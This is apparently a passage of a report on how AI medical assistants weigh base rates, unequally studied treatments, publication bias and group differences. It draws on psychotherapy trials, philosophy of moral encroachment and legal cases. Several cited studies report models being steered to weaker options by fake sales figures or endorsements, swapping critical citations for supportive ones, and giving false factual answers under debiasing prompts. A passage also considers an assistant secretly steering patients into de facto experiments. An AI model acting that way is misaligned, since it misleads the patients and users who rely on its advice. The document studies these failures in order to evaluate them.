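Calculating the probabilities outside the language model applies the same formula to every patient and lets staff check each step. *MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to diagnosis. The language model only turns the patient's replies into structured findings and words the next question. A separate program holds tables of disease base rates and of how often each finding occurs with each disease. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, picks the question expected to be most informative, and gives a diagnosis only when one disease passes a set probability. A hospital can adapt the system to a new population by updating the tables, without retraining the language model.

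In simulated consultations, this system outperformed leading language models working alone. For one benchmark, the tables came from the same artificial dataset as the test patients, which probably helped. But Kesmen and colleagues report that the advantage remained when a language model supplied the tables and the same model served as the competing doctor. The program treats findings as independent once the disease is known, so it can overcount the evidence from two symptoms that usually occur together. A table with the wrong frequencies for local patients also leads to wrong answers, even when the arithmetic is exact.

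A separate calculation is safer when a probability near a threshold decides what happens to the patient, provided the hospital has a reliable local rate and has checked the model's probabilities. If a doctor only wants a list of possible diagnoses to consider, stating the local rate in the prompt may be enough. Using both methods on the same estimate is a mistake because it counts the local rate twice. For example, if stating a local rate of 1% in the prompt has already lowered the model's probability to 9%, applying the formula as well lowers it to 0.2%.

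## Weighing options that have been studied unequally

An assistant that knows how likely each condition is must still choose between treatments, and researchers have studied some far more than others. People often say that the better-studied treatment has "more evidence", which can mean four things: more text about it, more studies of it, a more precise estimate of its benefit, or a larger benefit. The amount of text is the worst guide, because of reporting bias and because one trial can lead to a journal article, a press release and a hundred web pages. The number of studies is a little better, but it leaves out their size and quality. Only the size of the benefit and the precision of the estimate bear directly on what to recommend, and only for people like those studied.

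### Adjusting an estimate for its precision

In this invented example, treatments of a certain kind reduce symptoms by an average of 0.40 standard deviations of patients' symptom scores. The true benefits of individual treatments vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.15. This average and spread form the *prior*, the best guess about a treatment before anyone looks at its own trials. Option A's estimated benefit in trials is 0.50, with a *standard error* of 0.05, which is roughly how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance. Option B's estimated benefit is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.25.

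B looks better, but an estimate that imprecise could easily be too high by luck. Bayes' rule moves each estimate towards the prior, and moves imprecise ones further:

weighted benefit = prior + *w* × (estimate − prior)

*w* = (prior SD)² / [(prior SD)² + (standard error)²]

For A, *w* is 0.0225/(0.0225 + 0.0025) = 0.90, and the weighted benefit is 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.49.

| Option | Estimate | Standard error | *w* | Weighted benefit |
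|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| B after larger trials | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

A ranks higher despite its lower estimate. If larger trials cut B's standard error to 0.10 and leave its estimate unchanged, B rises to 0.50, slightly ahead of A. The order switches when B's standard error falls below about 0.12. The result also depends on the prior. Someone who thinks treatments of this kind vary twice as much, with a standard deviation of 0.30, would get 0.50 for A and 0.49 for B.

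The calculation does not use the number of publications. More trials can help A only by reducing its standard error, which for a trial with two equal groups is about 2/√*N*, where *N* is the number of patients. A's standard error of 0.05 therefore corresponds to about 1,600 patients, and it makes little difference whether they took part in one trial or forty, provided the trials measured the same effect. Forty more articles about the same 1,600 patients would leave A at 0.49 but make its name much more common in a training corpus.

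### What the trials of psychotherapy support

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits, is a good test of these distinctions. It has been studied in many more trials than any other talking therapy. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (2024) found that 55% of the depression trials it analysed included CBT, while no other therapy appeared in more than 9%. *Psychological Treatments for Depression in Adolescents* (2021) identified 96 trials of CBT but excluded 74 of them from its review.

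Many of these trials are weak. Only 36% of those in the 2024 analysis had a low risk of bias on every criterion. Trials that compare a therapy with a waiting list also give larger effects than trials that compare it with usual care, so a therapy can look better because of its comparison group. *The Effects of Cognitive Therapy Versus ‘Treatment as Usual’* (Jakobsen, Hansen and colleagues, 2011) reviewed eight trials of cognitive therapy for major depression, with 719 participants in total, and found a high risk of bias in all eight.

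There is still a good case that CBT works. *The efficacy of cognitive behavioral therapy on reducing suicidal symptoms among adults* (2025) calls it the gold standard among psychological treatments for depression. The paper cites large meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many trials) and notes that NICE, the body that writes clinical guidance for England, recommends CBT as a first-line therapy. But the same passage describes CBT as about as effective as other mainstream psychotherapies, or even more effective. If it is only about as effective, it should be one of the first choices, but not the only one.

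Researchers disagree about whether the therapies differ at all. *Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies of Depression in Adults with Two Meta-Analytical Approaches* (Braun, Gregor and Tran, 2013) pooled 53 randomised trials that compared therapies directly, with 3,965 patients. At the end of treatment, CBT, behavioural activation, psychodynamic therapy and interpersonal therapy were about equally effective. Supportive therapy did somewhat worse on some measures, but the meta-analysis found no significant differences at follow-up.

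*Comparative clinical trials in psychotherapy* (2020) seems to point the other way. Across 157 comparisons from 137 trials, the average difference between therapies was 0.41 standard deviations, and 9% of the differences were 0.8 or more. But none of the differences is below zero, so the review apparently ignored which therapy did better, and chance alone would then produce a positive average. In trials of 40 patients, two equally good therapies would differ by about 0.25 on average. Even a real difference of 0.41 would support CBT only if CBT usually did better.

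A well-established benefit is easy to mistake for a larger one. *Which therapy works best for maternal depressive symptoms?* (2026) found that only CBT beat usual care by a statistically significant margin, reducing symptoms by 3.2 points more (95% interval 0.5 to 5.9). The runner-up reduced them by 2.7 points more than usual care (−0.6 to 6.0). The estimated gap between the two was only half a point, with an interval from 4.8 points in favour of CBT to 3.7 points in favour of the runner-up. These trials give hardly any reason to prefer CBT to the runner-up, though they do give a reason to prefer it to usual care.

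### What models recommend for mental health

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit of models' advice on mental health. It tested 41 models on 19 short case descriptions, each written as if by a clinician, a relative or the patient, and asked what they would recommend, either in general or within one type of treatment. For the 17 cases that described a condition, the most popular therapy appeared as an option in a median of 84% of the relevant answers. CBT appeared in 92.5% of those about generalised anxiety and 92.1% of those about social anxiety, and dialectical behaviour therapy in 98.5% of those about borderline personality disorder. Answers about medication varied more, with a median of 60% for the most popular drug.

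These figures overstate how firmly the models recommended each option, because Flathers and colleagues counted every mention of an option that did not advise against it. Many mentions came with conditions. For example, of 541 answers about generalised anxiety that mentioned benzodiazepines (sedatives that can cause dependence), 539 included a warning, a time limit or a statement that other drugs should be tried first.

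A model may name a treatment often just because it is common in the training data. To check for this, Flathers and colleagues had 29 of the models rate every option on a fixed list as a first choice for the same cases, from −3 to +3. Options that the models named more often generally got higher ratings (median rank correlation 0.57). Of the 132 therapies that appeared in at least 5% of answers, only two had an average rating below zero. This makes it less likely that the models name therapies they would rate poorly when asked to assess them. But the same training text could have inflated the ratings too, so they are not independent evidence. The audit also deliberately had no list of correct answers to compare them with.

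Levkovich (2025), in *Evaluating Diagnostic Accuracy and Treatment Efficacy in Mental Health*, compared the recommendations of four models, tested in May 2024, with those of 1,536 general practitioners, psychiatrists and psychologists. For social phobia, the models recommended CBT more often than the professionals did, but they also recommended most other options more often. For depression, three of the four models always recommended a counsellor and the fourth did so 80% of the time, compared with 86% of general practitioners, 53% of psychologists and 49% of psychiatrists. A high rate for CBT in such a study may therefore reflect a tendency to recommend many options more than a preference for CBT. The professionals are also an uncertain standard, because they disagreed with each other, partly along professional lines. For depression, 95% of general practitioners advised seeing a general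 practitioner, compared with 76% of psychologists.

A skew towards CBT is justified when the alternative is no treatment, or a therapy with no good trials, because the benefit of CBT is well measured and any benefit of the alternative is doubtful. For depression, the evidence does not justify a skew towards CBT over the other therapies that did equally well in direct comparisons. Recommending CBT to everyone with depression would do patients little harm on average, but the assistant would have no grounds for implying that those other therapies are inferior. It should base its recommendation on the patient's preferences, the waiting time and any earlier treatment. Anxiety and borderline personality disorder need their own direct comparisons, because the results for depression may not apply to them.

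### Results that never reach the literature

The weighting assumes unbiased estimates, but estimates from published trials are often biased. *Publication bias* arises when trials with favourable results are more likely to appear in journals. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) measured it by comparing journal articles with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to which companies must submit their trials when they seek approval for a drug.

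The files covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA judged 38 of them positive, and companies or researchers published 37 of those. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 never appeared in journals, 11 appeared as positive, and only 3 appeared accurately. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) looked positive, compared with 38 of all 74 (51%) in the files. The average effect was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the files, so publication had inflated it by about a third.

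In the invented example, if the same inflation affected only A's trials, A's estimate and weighted benefit would both fall to 0.38, and B would come out ahead with 0.44. If the inflation were the same for A, B and the treatments behind the prior, all the figures would shrink together and A would stay ahead. An assistant can't make this correction by reading more journal articles. A developer can add regulators' files and trial registries to the assistant's retrieval library, so that it can at least see which trials finished but weren't published. This is harder for talking therapies, which generally don't need a regulator's approval.

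Funding affects which trials happen. A company with a patent on a drug can recover the cost of a large trial through sales, but nobody can do that with exercise or a talking therapy. A treatment may therefore have few trials only because nobody stood to profit from them. When trials are lacking, the weighting rightly relies more on the prior, but the lack is not itself a sign that the treatment fails.

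Trials also leave people out, such as pregnant women or patients with several illnesses. Suppose A's trials excluded patients like the current one, and A's benefit for them could differ from the trial result by about 0.20 in either direction. Adding the square of 0.20 to the square of A's standard error lowers *w* from 0.90 to 0.35 and A's weighted benefit from 0.49 to 0.43. If B's one small trial did include such patients, B now leads with 0.44, because its rougher estimate comes from the relevant patients.

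The same problem arises when an AI system delivers the treatment, because nearly all the trials of CBT tested human therapists. In *All Therapies Are Equal*, Liu (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini act as a therapist from each of four schools in turn, over 240 simulated sessions. Solution-focused brief therapy produced a significantly larger projected improvement in depression than CBT. The patients were scripted AI characters, so this is very weak evidence about people, but it is a reason not to assume that therapies rank the same when a chatbot provides them.

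### Separating certainty from strength of advice

Many guideline groups use the GRADE system (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. Certainty ranges from high to very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and reviewers lower the rating if the trials are prone to bias, disagree with each other, are imprecise, or tested different people or treatments from those in question, or if publication bias is likely. A recommendation is either strong or weak, depending on the certainty of the evidence, the balance of benefits and harms, cost, and how much patients' preferences vary.

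The strength of a recommendation can differ from the certainty of the evidence behind it. Guideline writers may strongly recommend a treatment on low-certainty evidence if the patient would probably die without it. If a treatment has a small benefit and an unpleasant side effect, they may recommend it only weakly, even on high-certainty evidence, because informed patients will differ on whether to take it.

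Models usually describe treatments in words that blur this distinction. Flathers and colleagues found that 47% of answers about therapy called an option "evidence-based" and 26% called one the "gold standard", while only about 4% mentioned NICE. A patient can't tell from either phrase whether the evidence shows that CBT works or that it works better than the alternatives. A clearer answer would rate the two claims separately. For example, an answer about depression might be that there is good evidence that CBT helps but little evidence that it helps more than interpersonal therapy, and that the choice can depend on the patient's preference.

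Reviewers can apply the same system to studies of the assistants. In *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies and found that the certainty of the evidence was generally low. More than half of the studies used written cases or simulations. Only seven collected data in real time or had people interact with a model live, whether in real-world use or in controlled research interviews. The audits by Flathers and by Levkovich also used written cases, so they are good evidence of how models respond to a tidy description of a patient but weaker evidence of what patients are told.

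### Sales, reviews and citations

Popularity can be used in place of evidence, and several recent studies suggest that models give it a lot of weight. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop where three models chose between eight products. They randomly varied prices, ratings, numbers of reviews, positions and labels to measure the effect of each. They estimate that doubling a product's number of reviews raises its chance of selection from 10% to 13–16%, depending on the model. An "Overall Pick" label from the shop raises it from 10% to 20–43%, while a "Sponsored" label lowers it to about 8% or 9%.

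Favouring products with more reviews is partly sensible. An average rating from 2,000 buyers is more precise than the same rating from five, so it should move less towards the prior. But extra reviews should count against a product with a below-average rating, because they make it less likely that the low rating was bad luck. The statistical model that Allouah and colleagues fitted gives the same bonus for extra reviews whatever the rating, so it can't distinguish agents that use the number of reviews to judge precision from agents that simply favour popular products.

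Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, tested cases in which one option was better by design. In the shopping task, the best product met every requirement and the others each missed one. They then attached a cue to a weaker option. The cues varied by task and condition, and included a claim that a product had sold more than 10,000 units in the past month, a false endorsement and a prestigious employer. Models including Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 often switched to the weaker option, even though they could identify the better one without the cue. The researchers deliberately kept the gap in quality small, so the cues would probably matter less where one option is much better.

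In mental health, apps are the clearest example of models recommending popular options. When Flathers and colleagues asked about apps for a person with ordinary situational stress, 84% of answers recommended Headspace, a widely downloaded meditation app. For a person who had lost a spouse three weeks earlier, 84% recommended its competitor Calm. The models recommended both apps for all 19 cases. When the question did not mention apps, only 6.5% of answers about stress recommended Headspace and 1.1% of those about bereavement recommended Calm, so most of these recommendations depended on the question mentioning apps. Flathers and colleagues can't tell whether the models favored these two apps because of frequent mentions in the training data, marketing aimed at AI systems, or something else.

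A similar preference affects which research a model cites. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers on computational linguistics and had six models fill the gaps. Overall, the models chose older papers than the human authors had, with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations. Between 11% and 17% of the models' citation sentences were critical (disputing or contrasting with earlier work), compared with 19% of the human ones. The models replaced 12% to 31% of the original critical sentences with supportive ones.

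One reason for the gap in citations may be that models remember famous papers more accurately. Liu and colleagues dropped references that they could not match to a real paper, which removed far more of the models' references than the humans'. Letting GPT-5.1 search the web did not make its citations noticeably more critical. If medical assistants behave the same way, they will tend to support a treatment with its most famous early trial and miss a later one that failed to repeat the result. (Legal assistants may have a similar habit with prominent court cases.)

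A hospital can test whether a treatment's popularity influences the assistant separately from the evidence. It can describe two unnamed treatments with the estimates and standard errors from the invented example, then vary only the number of articles about each one or the number of clinics that use it. If the assistant's choice changes, popularity is influencing it.

### Recommending the less-studied option

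If every patient gets the best-studied treatment, it will remain the best studied, and nobody will find out whether another is better. In the first version of the example, B trails A by 0.05 but still has about a 36% chance of being the better treatment. Suppose a study gives B to 300 patients who would otherwise have had A, and settles which is better. Those patients lose 0.05 each on average, or 15 in total. Every later patient then gets the better treatment and gains about 0.033 on average, so about 450 later patients would make up for the loss. A real study of that size would leave some doubt, so it would take more patients than this, but a common condition such as depression affects far more people than that.

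The usual reply is that a doctor has a duty to the patient being treated, and here the 300 patients bear the loss for other people's benefit. Someone who asks for advice expects it to serve their own interests, so an assistant that secretly steered them towards B to help future patients would be deceiving them.

This reply is a convincing objection to an assistant that experiments on its users, but it doesn't rule out trials. A patient can agree to join one, knowing that its purpose is partly to help others. Many research ethicists also require *equipoise*, meaning that experts are uncertain which treatment is better, so that neither group of patients has reason to expect worse results. When A looks clearly better, an assistant should recommend A and can mention a trial of B as a separate option.

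The two concerns often support the same choice. If A has already failed for a patient, its average of 0.49 is no longer a good estimate of how well A will work for them, and B may be the better choice for their own sake. If two therapies are about equally good, as several seem to be for depression, choosing the less-studied one doesn't leave the patient worse off on average, so the assistant can offer both and mention that one has been tested in many more trials.

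## Deciding whether a true difference between groups may count

The earlier steps assumed that an assistant should use any information that makes its estimates more accurate. That is harder to accept when the information is a person's race, sex or religion. In *Radical Moral Encroachment*, Basu imagines a club in Washington with 500 guests, of whom 5 are black, and 50 staff, all of whom are black. Everyone is in formal dress. A guest who wants her coat sees a black man standing to one side and concludes that he works there. Her chance of being right is 50 in 55, or 91%. Most people would change their plans for a 91% chance of rain, but many feel that this guest has wronged the man. Basu thinks she has wronged him even if he does work there.

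Yet few people object when a doctor considers lupus sooner in a woman than in a man with the same symptoms, although the doctor is also applying a group's base rate to one person. So the accuracy of a statistic does not settle whether an assistant may use it. Puddifoot (2019) discusses a dilemma that several philosophers have described, in which people who choose to treat everyone alike ignore real differences between groups and so make less accurate judgements.

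### Facts, values and open requests

Whether a group difference should affect an answer depends first on what the user wants to know. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of task. Facts can settle a *descriptive* question, such as whether women are overrepresented in an occupation. A *normative* question is about what people should do, such as whether employers should try harder to recruit from some group, and the answer depends on values. A *correlation* task, such as completing the sentence "The woman worked as...", leaves open whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be.

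An image generator can reasonably show people of several races when asked for a picture of "a doctor", because the request leaves race open. A picture of a historical army should be factually accurate, so the same behaviour was a mistake when Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis in 2024.

A medical assistant receives all three kinds of request. "What share of lupus patients are women?" is descriptive, "Should our clinic screen women first?" is normative, and "Write a case about a patient with lupus" is open. For open tasks, Wang and colleagues favour letting the user decide. For example, the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" doesn't specify the doctor's gender, so a translation program can offer both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". If a teacher requests a lupus case, the assistant could ask whether it should describe a typical patient or one whom students might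 overlook.

### Measuring difference awareness

*Difference awareness* is a model's ability to treat groups differently where facts or stated values call for it. Of the 37 fairness tests that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault.

They therefore built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. The four descriptive ones cover the religions of different countries, the make-up of occupations, the situations in which US law allows or requires different treatment, and the religious groups that could argue for asylum. The four normative ones ask which assumption about a person would be more harmful, which of two phrases is more harmful, which groups employers should try harder to recruit, and who should avoid using another culture's customs or dress. In one legal question, a shop bans employees from wearing anything on their heads. It can refuse to let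 an interviewee wear a baseball cap, but it may have to accommodate a hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice.

In each benchmark, half of the questions call for distinguishing between two groups and half call for treating them the same. The model can choose either group or answer that there is no difference. The letters below stand for the number of answers of each kind:

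| | First group | Second group | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions where the first group is correct | *A* | *B* | *C* |
| 1,000 questions where "no difference" is correct | *D* | *E* | *F* |

The researchers calculate two scores from these counts:

DiffAware = *A* / (*A* + *B* + *C*)

CtxtAware = *A* / (*A* + *D* + *E*)

DiffAware is the share of real differences that the model gets right. CtxtAware, short for contextual awareness, falls when the model picks a group although there is no real difference. Suppose a model answers a thousand questions where the groups differ and a thousand where they don't. If it gets 700 of the first thousand right and wrongly picks a group in 300 of the second, it scores 0.7 on both measures. A model that always answers "no difference" scores zero on DiffAware, even though it gets all of the second thousand right. A model that always picks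 a group, and picks the correct group whenever there is a real difference, scores 1 on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware. Random guessing scores about a third on both.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 families in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o did best on popular fairness tests, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1, but they rarely passed 0.75 on the new measures, DiffAware and CtxtAware. More capable models, as measured by a general test of knowledge, scored higher on CtxtAware but no better on DiffAware.

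The researchers then gave three of the larger models four instructions that other teams had proposed for reducing bias, such as a request to avoid stereotypes. DiffAware fell in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither sex was. The asylum questions were an exception, perhaps because a model instructed to be less biased was more likely to grant one group's claim than to deny both. Instructions that encouraged the models to distinguish between groups raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware, so they did not make the models better at judging when a distinction was appropriate.

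These models are all old now, so their scores may not apply to current assistants. The results on the descriptive questions are more convincing because those questions have factual answers. A low score on a normative benchmark may only mean that the model applied different values. For example, under the answer key, employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black Americans as management analysts, which an opponent of affirmative action would dispute. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to choose the benchmarks whose values they share. The suite also has no medical questions, and its legal benchmark consists of 66 scenarios reworded many times.

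A hospital that tells its assistant to ignore patients' sex and race may get false answers to factual questions. The hospital can check for this by asking the same questions with and without the instruction, including some where sex or race affects the correct answer and some where neither does.

### Using base rates and avoiding prejudice

Basu's club is based on a true story that Gendler (2011) made well known among philosophers in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*. In 1995, the historian John Hope Franklin, the first black member of the Cosmos Club in Washington, hosted a dinner there on the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Gendler notes that the woman had apparently not failed to consider base rates, since nearly all of the club's attendants were black and very few of its members were.

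Gendler argues that people who reject racial inequality but live with it must either avoid learning true facts about how groups differ, which makes their judgements less accurate, or learn these facts and use mental effort to suppress the associations that come with them. She cites experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, in which most people accepted risk as a reason for charging higher insurance premiums in some neighbourhoods until they learned that the risk was correlated with race. She concludes that a society structured by race seems to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable".

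One objection is that better use of the evidence would have prevented the insult. Franklin was wearing a suit, and he told the woman that all of the attendants were in uniform, so the share of black men in suits who were attendants must have been close to zero. Many apparent conflicts between accuracy and fairness disappear once a more specific fact replaces the group statistic. But some remain, and Basu puts everyone in formal dress so that clothing can't settle the question.

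*Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* replies to Gendler that people can avoid the costs she describes, because information stored in the mind is not always active and people can arrange their surroundings to keep it inactive. A hospital could do something similar by removing race from a patient's notes when the task doesn't require it. This would only partly work, because a name, address or preferred language can reveal much of the same information. It also doesn't help when a patient's sex or ancestry is medically relevant.

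### Demanding more evidence when the stakes are moral

Basu thinks the conflict between rationality and fairness is only apparent. How much evidence a belief needs depends partly on what is at stake. If a waiter is "pretty sure" that a dish contains no nuts, that is good enough for a diner who merely dislikes them, but not for one with a deadly allergy. *Moral encroachment* is the view that moral stakes can also affect how much evidence a belief needs. On this view, the club's history of excluding black people raises the threshold, so the guest's 91% isn't enough. Her belief is then unjustified as well as unfair, and a rational person would not hold it.

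Other supporters explain the higher threshold differently. According to Gardiner's *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, the philosopher Sarah Moss holds that we must keep in mind that a person may be an exception to a statistic about their group. On this view, even believing that the man is *probably* staff can wrong him.

Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, gives a version that is easier to apply. Taking something for granted means ignoring the chance that it is false. Bolinger allows this if the best action would be the same for someone who was certain, or if the evidence is strong enough in kind to rule out the alternative. Suppose that asking the man for the coat saves the guest a wait worth 1 unit if he is staff, and does *C* units of harm if he is a guest. Asking is worthwhile only if

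(50/55) × 1 > (5/55) × *C*

which means that *C* must be below 10. If the harm is greater, she should wait for clearer evidence, although she would ask if she were certain.

Even if a single mistake of this kind seems minor, it could count as ten times worse than a short wait because, as Bolinger argues, the same people suffer it repeatedly, from many strangers who use the same shortcut. Together, the mistakes deprive these people of status and opportunities, and anyone who knowingly adds to the pattern has a stronger moral reason to stop. This concern applies well to AI assistants because one model can make the same inference about the same group in thousands of clinics.

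Bolinger's account also explains why some generalisations are acceptable. If Franklin had worn a staff uniform to a fancy-dress party, a guest who mistook him for an attendant would have done nothing wrong, because he chose to wear something that people reasonably rely on to identify staff. This justification doesn't extend to assumptions based on race, because people don't choose their race.

Gardiner objects that moral encroachment can make a set of beliefs incoherent. A teacher might believe that half of the class will do better than average while refusing to believe that anyone will do worse, which may be kind but isn't rational. The problem is more serious for an assistant that states probabilities. Suppose two equally large groups have disease risks of 5% and 15%. If the assistant reports 5% for the first group but caps the second at 10% to avoid a stigma, its average is 7.5% when the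 true average is 10%. It also understates the risk for the patients who need care most. Gardiner adds that recognising injustice often requires group statistics. For example, US imprisonment is unjust partly because being black makes a person more likely to go to prison.

Bolinger's version largely avoids this objection, because it concerns what people take for granted and need not change the probabilities. The assistant can report 15% and still require more evidence before it recommends something that would harm a patient who doesn't have the disease. Moss's version is more vulnerable to the objection, since it also applies to beliefs about what is probable. Gardiner's own solution is that such statistics usually support only a belief about what is likely. If 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and one has died, the evidence shows only that it was probably yellow. This is good advice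 for wording an answer, but it doesn't settle what to do given the probability.

Another objection is that people would have to be more careful in forming beliefs about disadvantaged groups than about others, which could be a form of unequal treatment. Basu mostly accepts this consequence, because correcting an injustice can require practices that look unfair. She also suggests that moral stakes sometimes lower the threshold for justified belief, as when a woman reports a sexual assault and others have a history of dismissing such reports. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* considers racial generalisations that high moral stakes make easier to justify. So accepting moral encroachment doesn't mean that an assistant should always ignore a group difference. If a missed disease would be fatal and the test is harmless, the stakes favour using the difference.

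### Statistics that are true but do not carry over

A true statistic can also mislead people about when it applies. Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its *projectability*, meaning whether people may extend it to cases they haven't observed. People who believe a statistic usually have some idea, perhaps unspoken, of the conditions under which it holds. If that idea is wrong, they will reason badly from an accurate statistic.

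In an invented example, patients from one ethnic group miss 30% of their appointments at a clinic, and other patients miss 10%. Most members of the group live in a district with no bus to the clinic. The figures are correct, but an assistant that learned "this group misses appointments" would predict the same rate at a clinic next to their homes, or after the city added a bus route. It might then recommend against treatments that need regular visits. Arguments for many policies make a similar projection. *Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds* (2023) points out that arguments for both racial profiling and affirmative action begin with a statistic, project it into the future, and then propose a policy.

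One objection to Munton's account is that people oppose using even some group differences that carry over very well to new cases. Women have outlived men in most countries for a long time, but charging them more for a pension is still controversial. Munton can reply that poor projectability may explain many, though not all, of our worries about group statistics. For an assistant, it is best to check projectability before considering fairness. A reviewer can ask what produced the difference and whether the same cause is present where the assistant will work.

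### Evidence about a group and evidence about a person

Courts are often reluctant to rely on group statistics even when nobody's race or sex is at issue. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, describes a driver, Mrs Smith, who crashes while avoiding a taxi. She didn't see its colour, but Red Cab operated six out of ten taxis in town that night and Green Cab operated the rest, so the chance that Red Cab was responsible is 60%. A civil claim only has to be more probable than not, so Red Cab should apparently pay, but most people are uneasy about that.

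Thomson suspects that people want *individualized* evidence, which is causally connected to what happened in the particular case. A witness who says the taxi looked red provides it, because a red taxi would explain what the witness saw. Evidence that Red Cab's drivers had come from a drunken party would also count, because the party would explain the accident. Statistics can count too, as when the racial makeup of an employer's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population. An intention to discriminate could explain both that difference and the rejection of a particular applicant.

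Critics reply that individualized evidence can be less reliable than statistics. Gendler takes an example from a CIA training text about a pilot who identifies enemy planes correctly 80% of the time. In the area, 85% of the planes are Vietnamese and 15% are Cambodian. Out of 100 planes, the pilot will call 29 Cambodian, 12 correctly and 17 wrongly. So a plane he calls Cambodian has only a 41% chance of being Cambodian, and a court that trusted him over the base rate would usually be wrong.

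Thomson accepts that ignoring base rates is a mistake, but replies that individualized evidence is valuable for something other than raising the probability. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain her idea as a kind of guarantee that a correct verdict is not correct merely by luck. Bolinger describes a related test from David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher, called *sensitivity*. Evidence is sensitive when we would not have had it if the claim were false. If the taxi had been green, the witness would probably not have called it red, but Red Cab would still have operated six out of ten taxis.

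Not everyone agrees that courts should care about this. Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistical evidence can be enough for a conviction or a finding of liability. If sensitive evidence leads to more wrong verdicts, it is hard to see why anyone should prefer it. One good answer concerns who suffers from the mistakes, which Bolinger raises about a similar case with buses. Suppose there are 100 accidents like Mrs Smith's, of which Red Cab caused 60:

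| How the court decides | Accidents wrongly blamed on Red Cab | Accidents wrongly blamed on Green Cab |
|---|---|---|
| By share of taxis | 40 | 0 |
| By a witness who is right 80% of the time | 8 | 12 |

If the court judges by each company's share of taxis, Red Cab pays for every accident, however carefully its drivers behave, and Green Cab has no reason to drive carefully. Relying on the witness produces fewer mistakes and spreads them more evenly between the companies. The choice would be harder if the witness were less accurate than the statistic, because the court would then have to accept more mistakes to spread them more fairly.

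Medical evidence divides in a similar way. A positive test is individualized evidence because the disease would explain the result, and so is a history of smoking, because smoking can cause the disease. Belonging to a group with a high rate of the disease may be only statistical evidence, unless membership is connected to a cause such as an inherited gene. But unlike a verdict, a recommendation to have a test doesn't blame the patient for anything, and the patient can refuse. A group statistic too weak to hold someone liable can therefore be a good enough reason to offer them a test.

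### Accurate statistics that courts have rejected

In some areas, the law forbids acting on a group difference even when it is real. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required its female employees to contribute about 15% more than men to their pensions, because women live longer on average and so collect more. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that this was illegal sex discrimination in employment. The Court accepted that the generalisation was true, but many women die earlier than the average man, and they had paid more without getting the benefit. The Court held that the law protects individuals, so an employer can't treat a woman simply as a member of her sex. It also noted that men's heavier smoking might explain part of the difference in lifespan.

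The best argument for the department is that equal contributions make men subsidise women. Suppose a pension pays $10,000 a year, and that men collect it for 17 years on average and women for 20. Ignoring interest, an average man's pension costs $170,000 and an average woman's $200,000. If there are as many men as women and everyone contributes $185,000, the average man pays $15,000 more than his pension costs. The Court replied that insurance always involves such subsidies. Healthy workers help pay for the care of sick ones, for example, and nobody considers that unfair.

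The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result in *Test-Achats* (2011). An EU directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but let countries make exceptions where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Court struck down the exception, effective December 2012, because it had no time limit and so could permanently defeat the directive's aim of equal treatment. Neither sex benefited from the ruling in every case. For example, insurers had to stop charging young women less than young men for car insurance, as they often had.

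Both rulings concern how to share costs between people. They don't prevent a doctor from considering a patient's sex when diagnosing a disease. An assistant that helps to set insurance premiums may therefore have to ignore a difference in lifespan that a medical assistant should take into account. (Tables of expected earnings or lifespan raise a related problem when courts calculate damages.)

### Questions for a reviewer

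When an assistant's recommendations differ between groups, a reviewer should first ask whether group membership causes the outcome or stands in for something else. In an invented example, a disease affects 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers, whatever their group. If 30% of group X and 10% of group Y smoke, the disease rates are 3.7% in X and 1.9% in Y. The difference between the groups is real, but it comes entirely from smoking. An assistant that uses only the group will tell a non-smoker in X that their risk is 3.7%, when it is 1%.

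The reviewer next checks whether a better variable is available. Here, the assistant can ask whether the patient smokes. The reviewer can then run a *counterfactual test*, which changes one attribute of a case and checks whether the recommendation changes. If the case already states that the patient doesn't smoke, changing the group from X to Y should make no difference. If the advice still changes, the assistant is relying on the group for no good reason. When the better variable is expensive or missing, the reviewer has to compare the cost of measuring it with the harm of using the group. The dispute over race in estimates of kidney function is partly about this choice.

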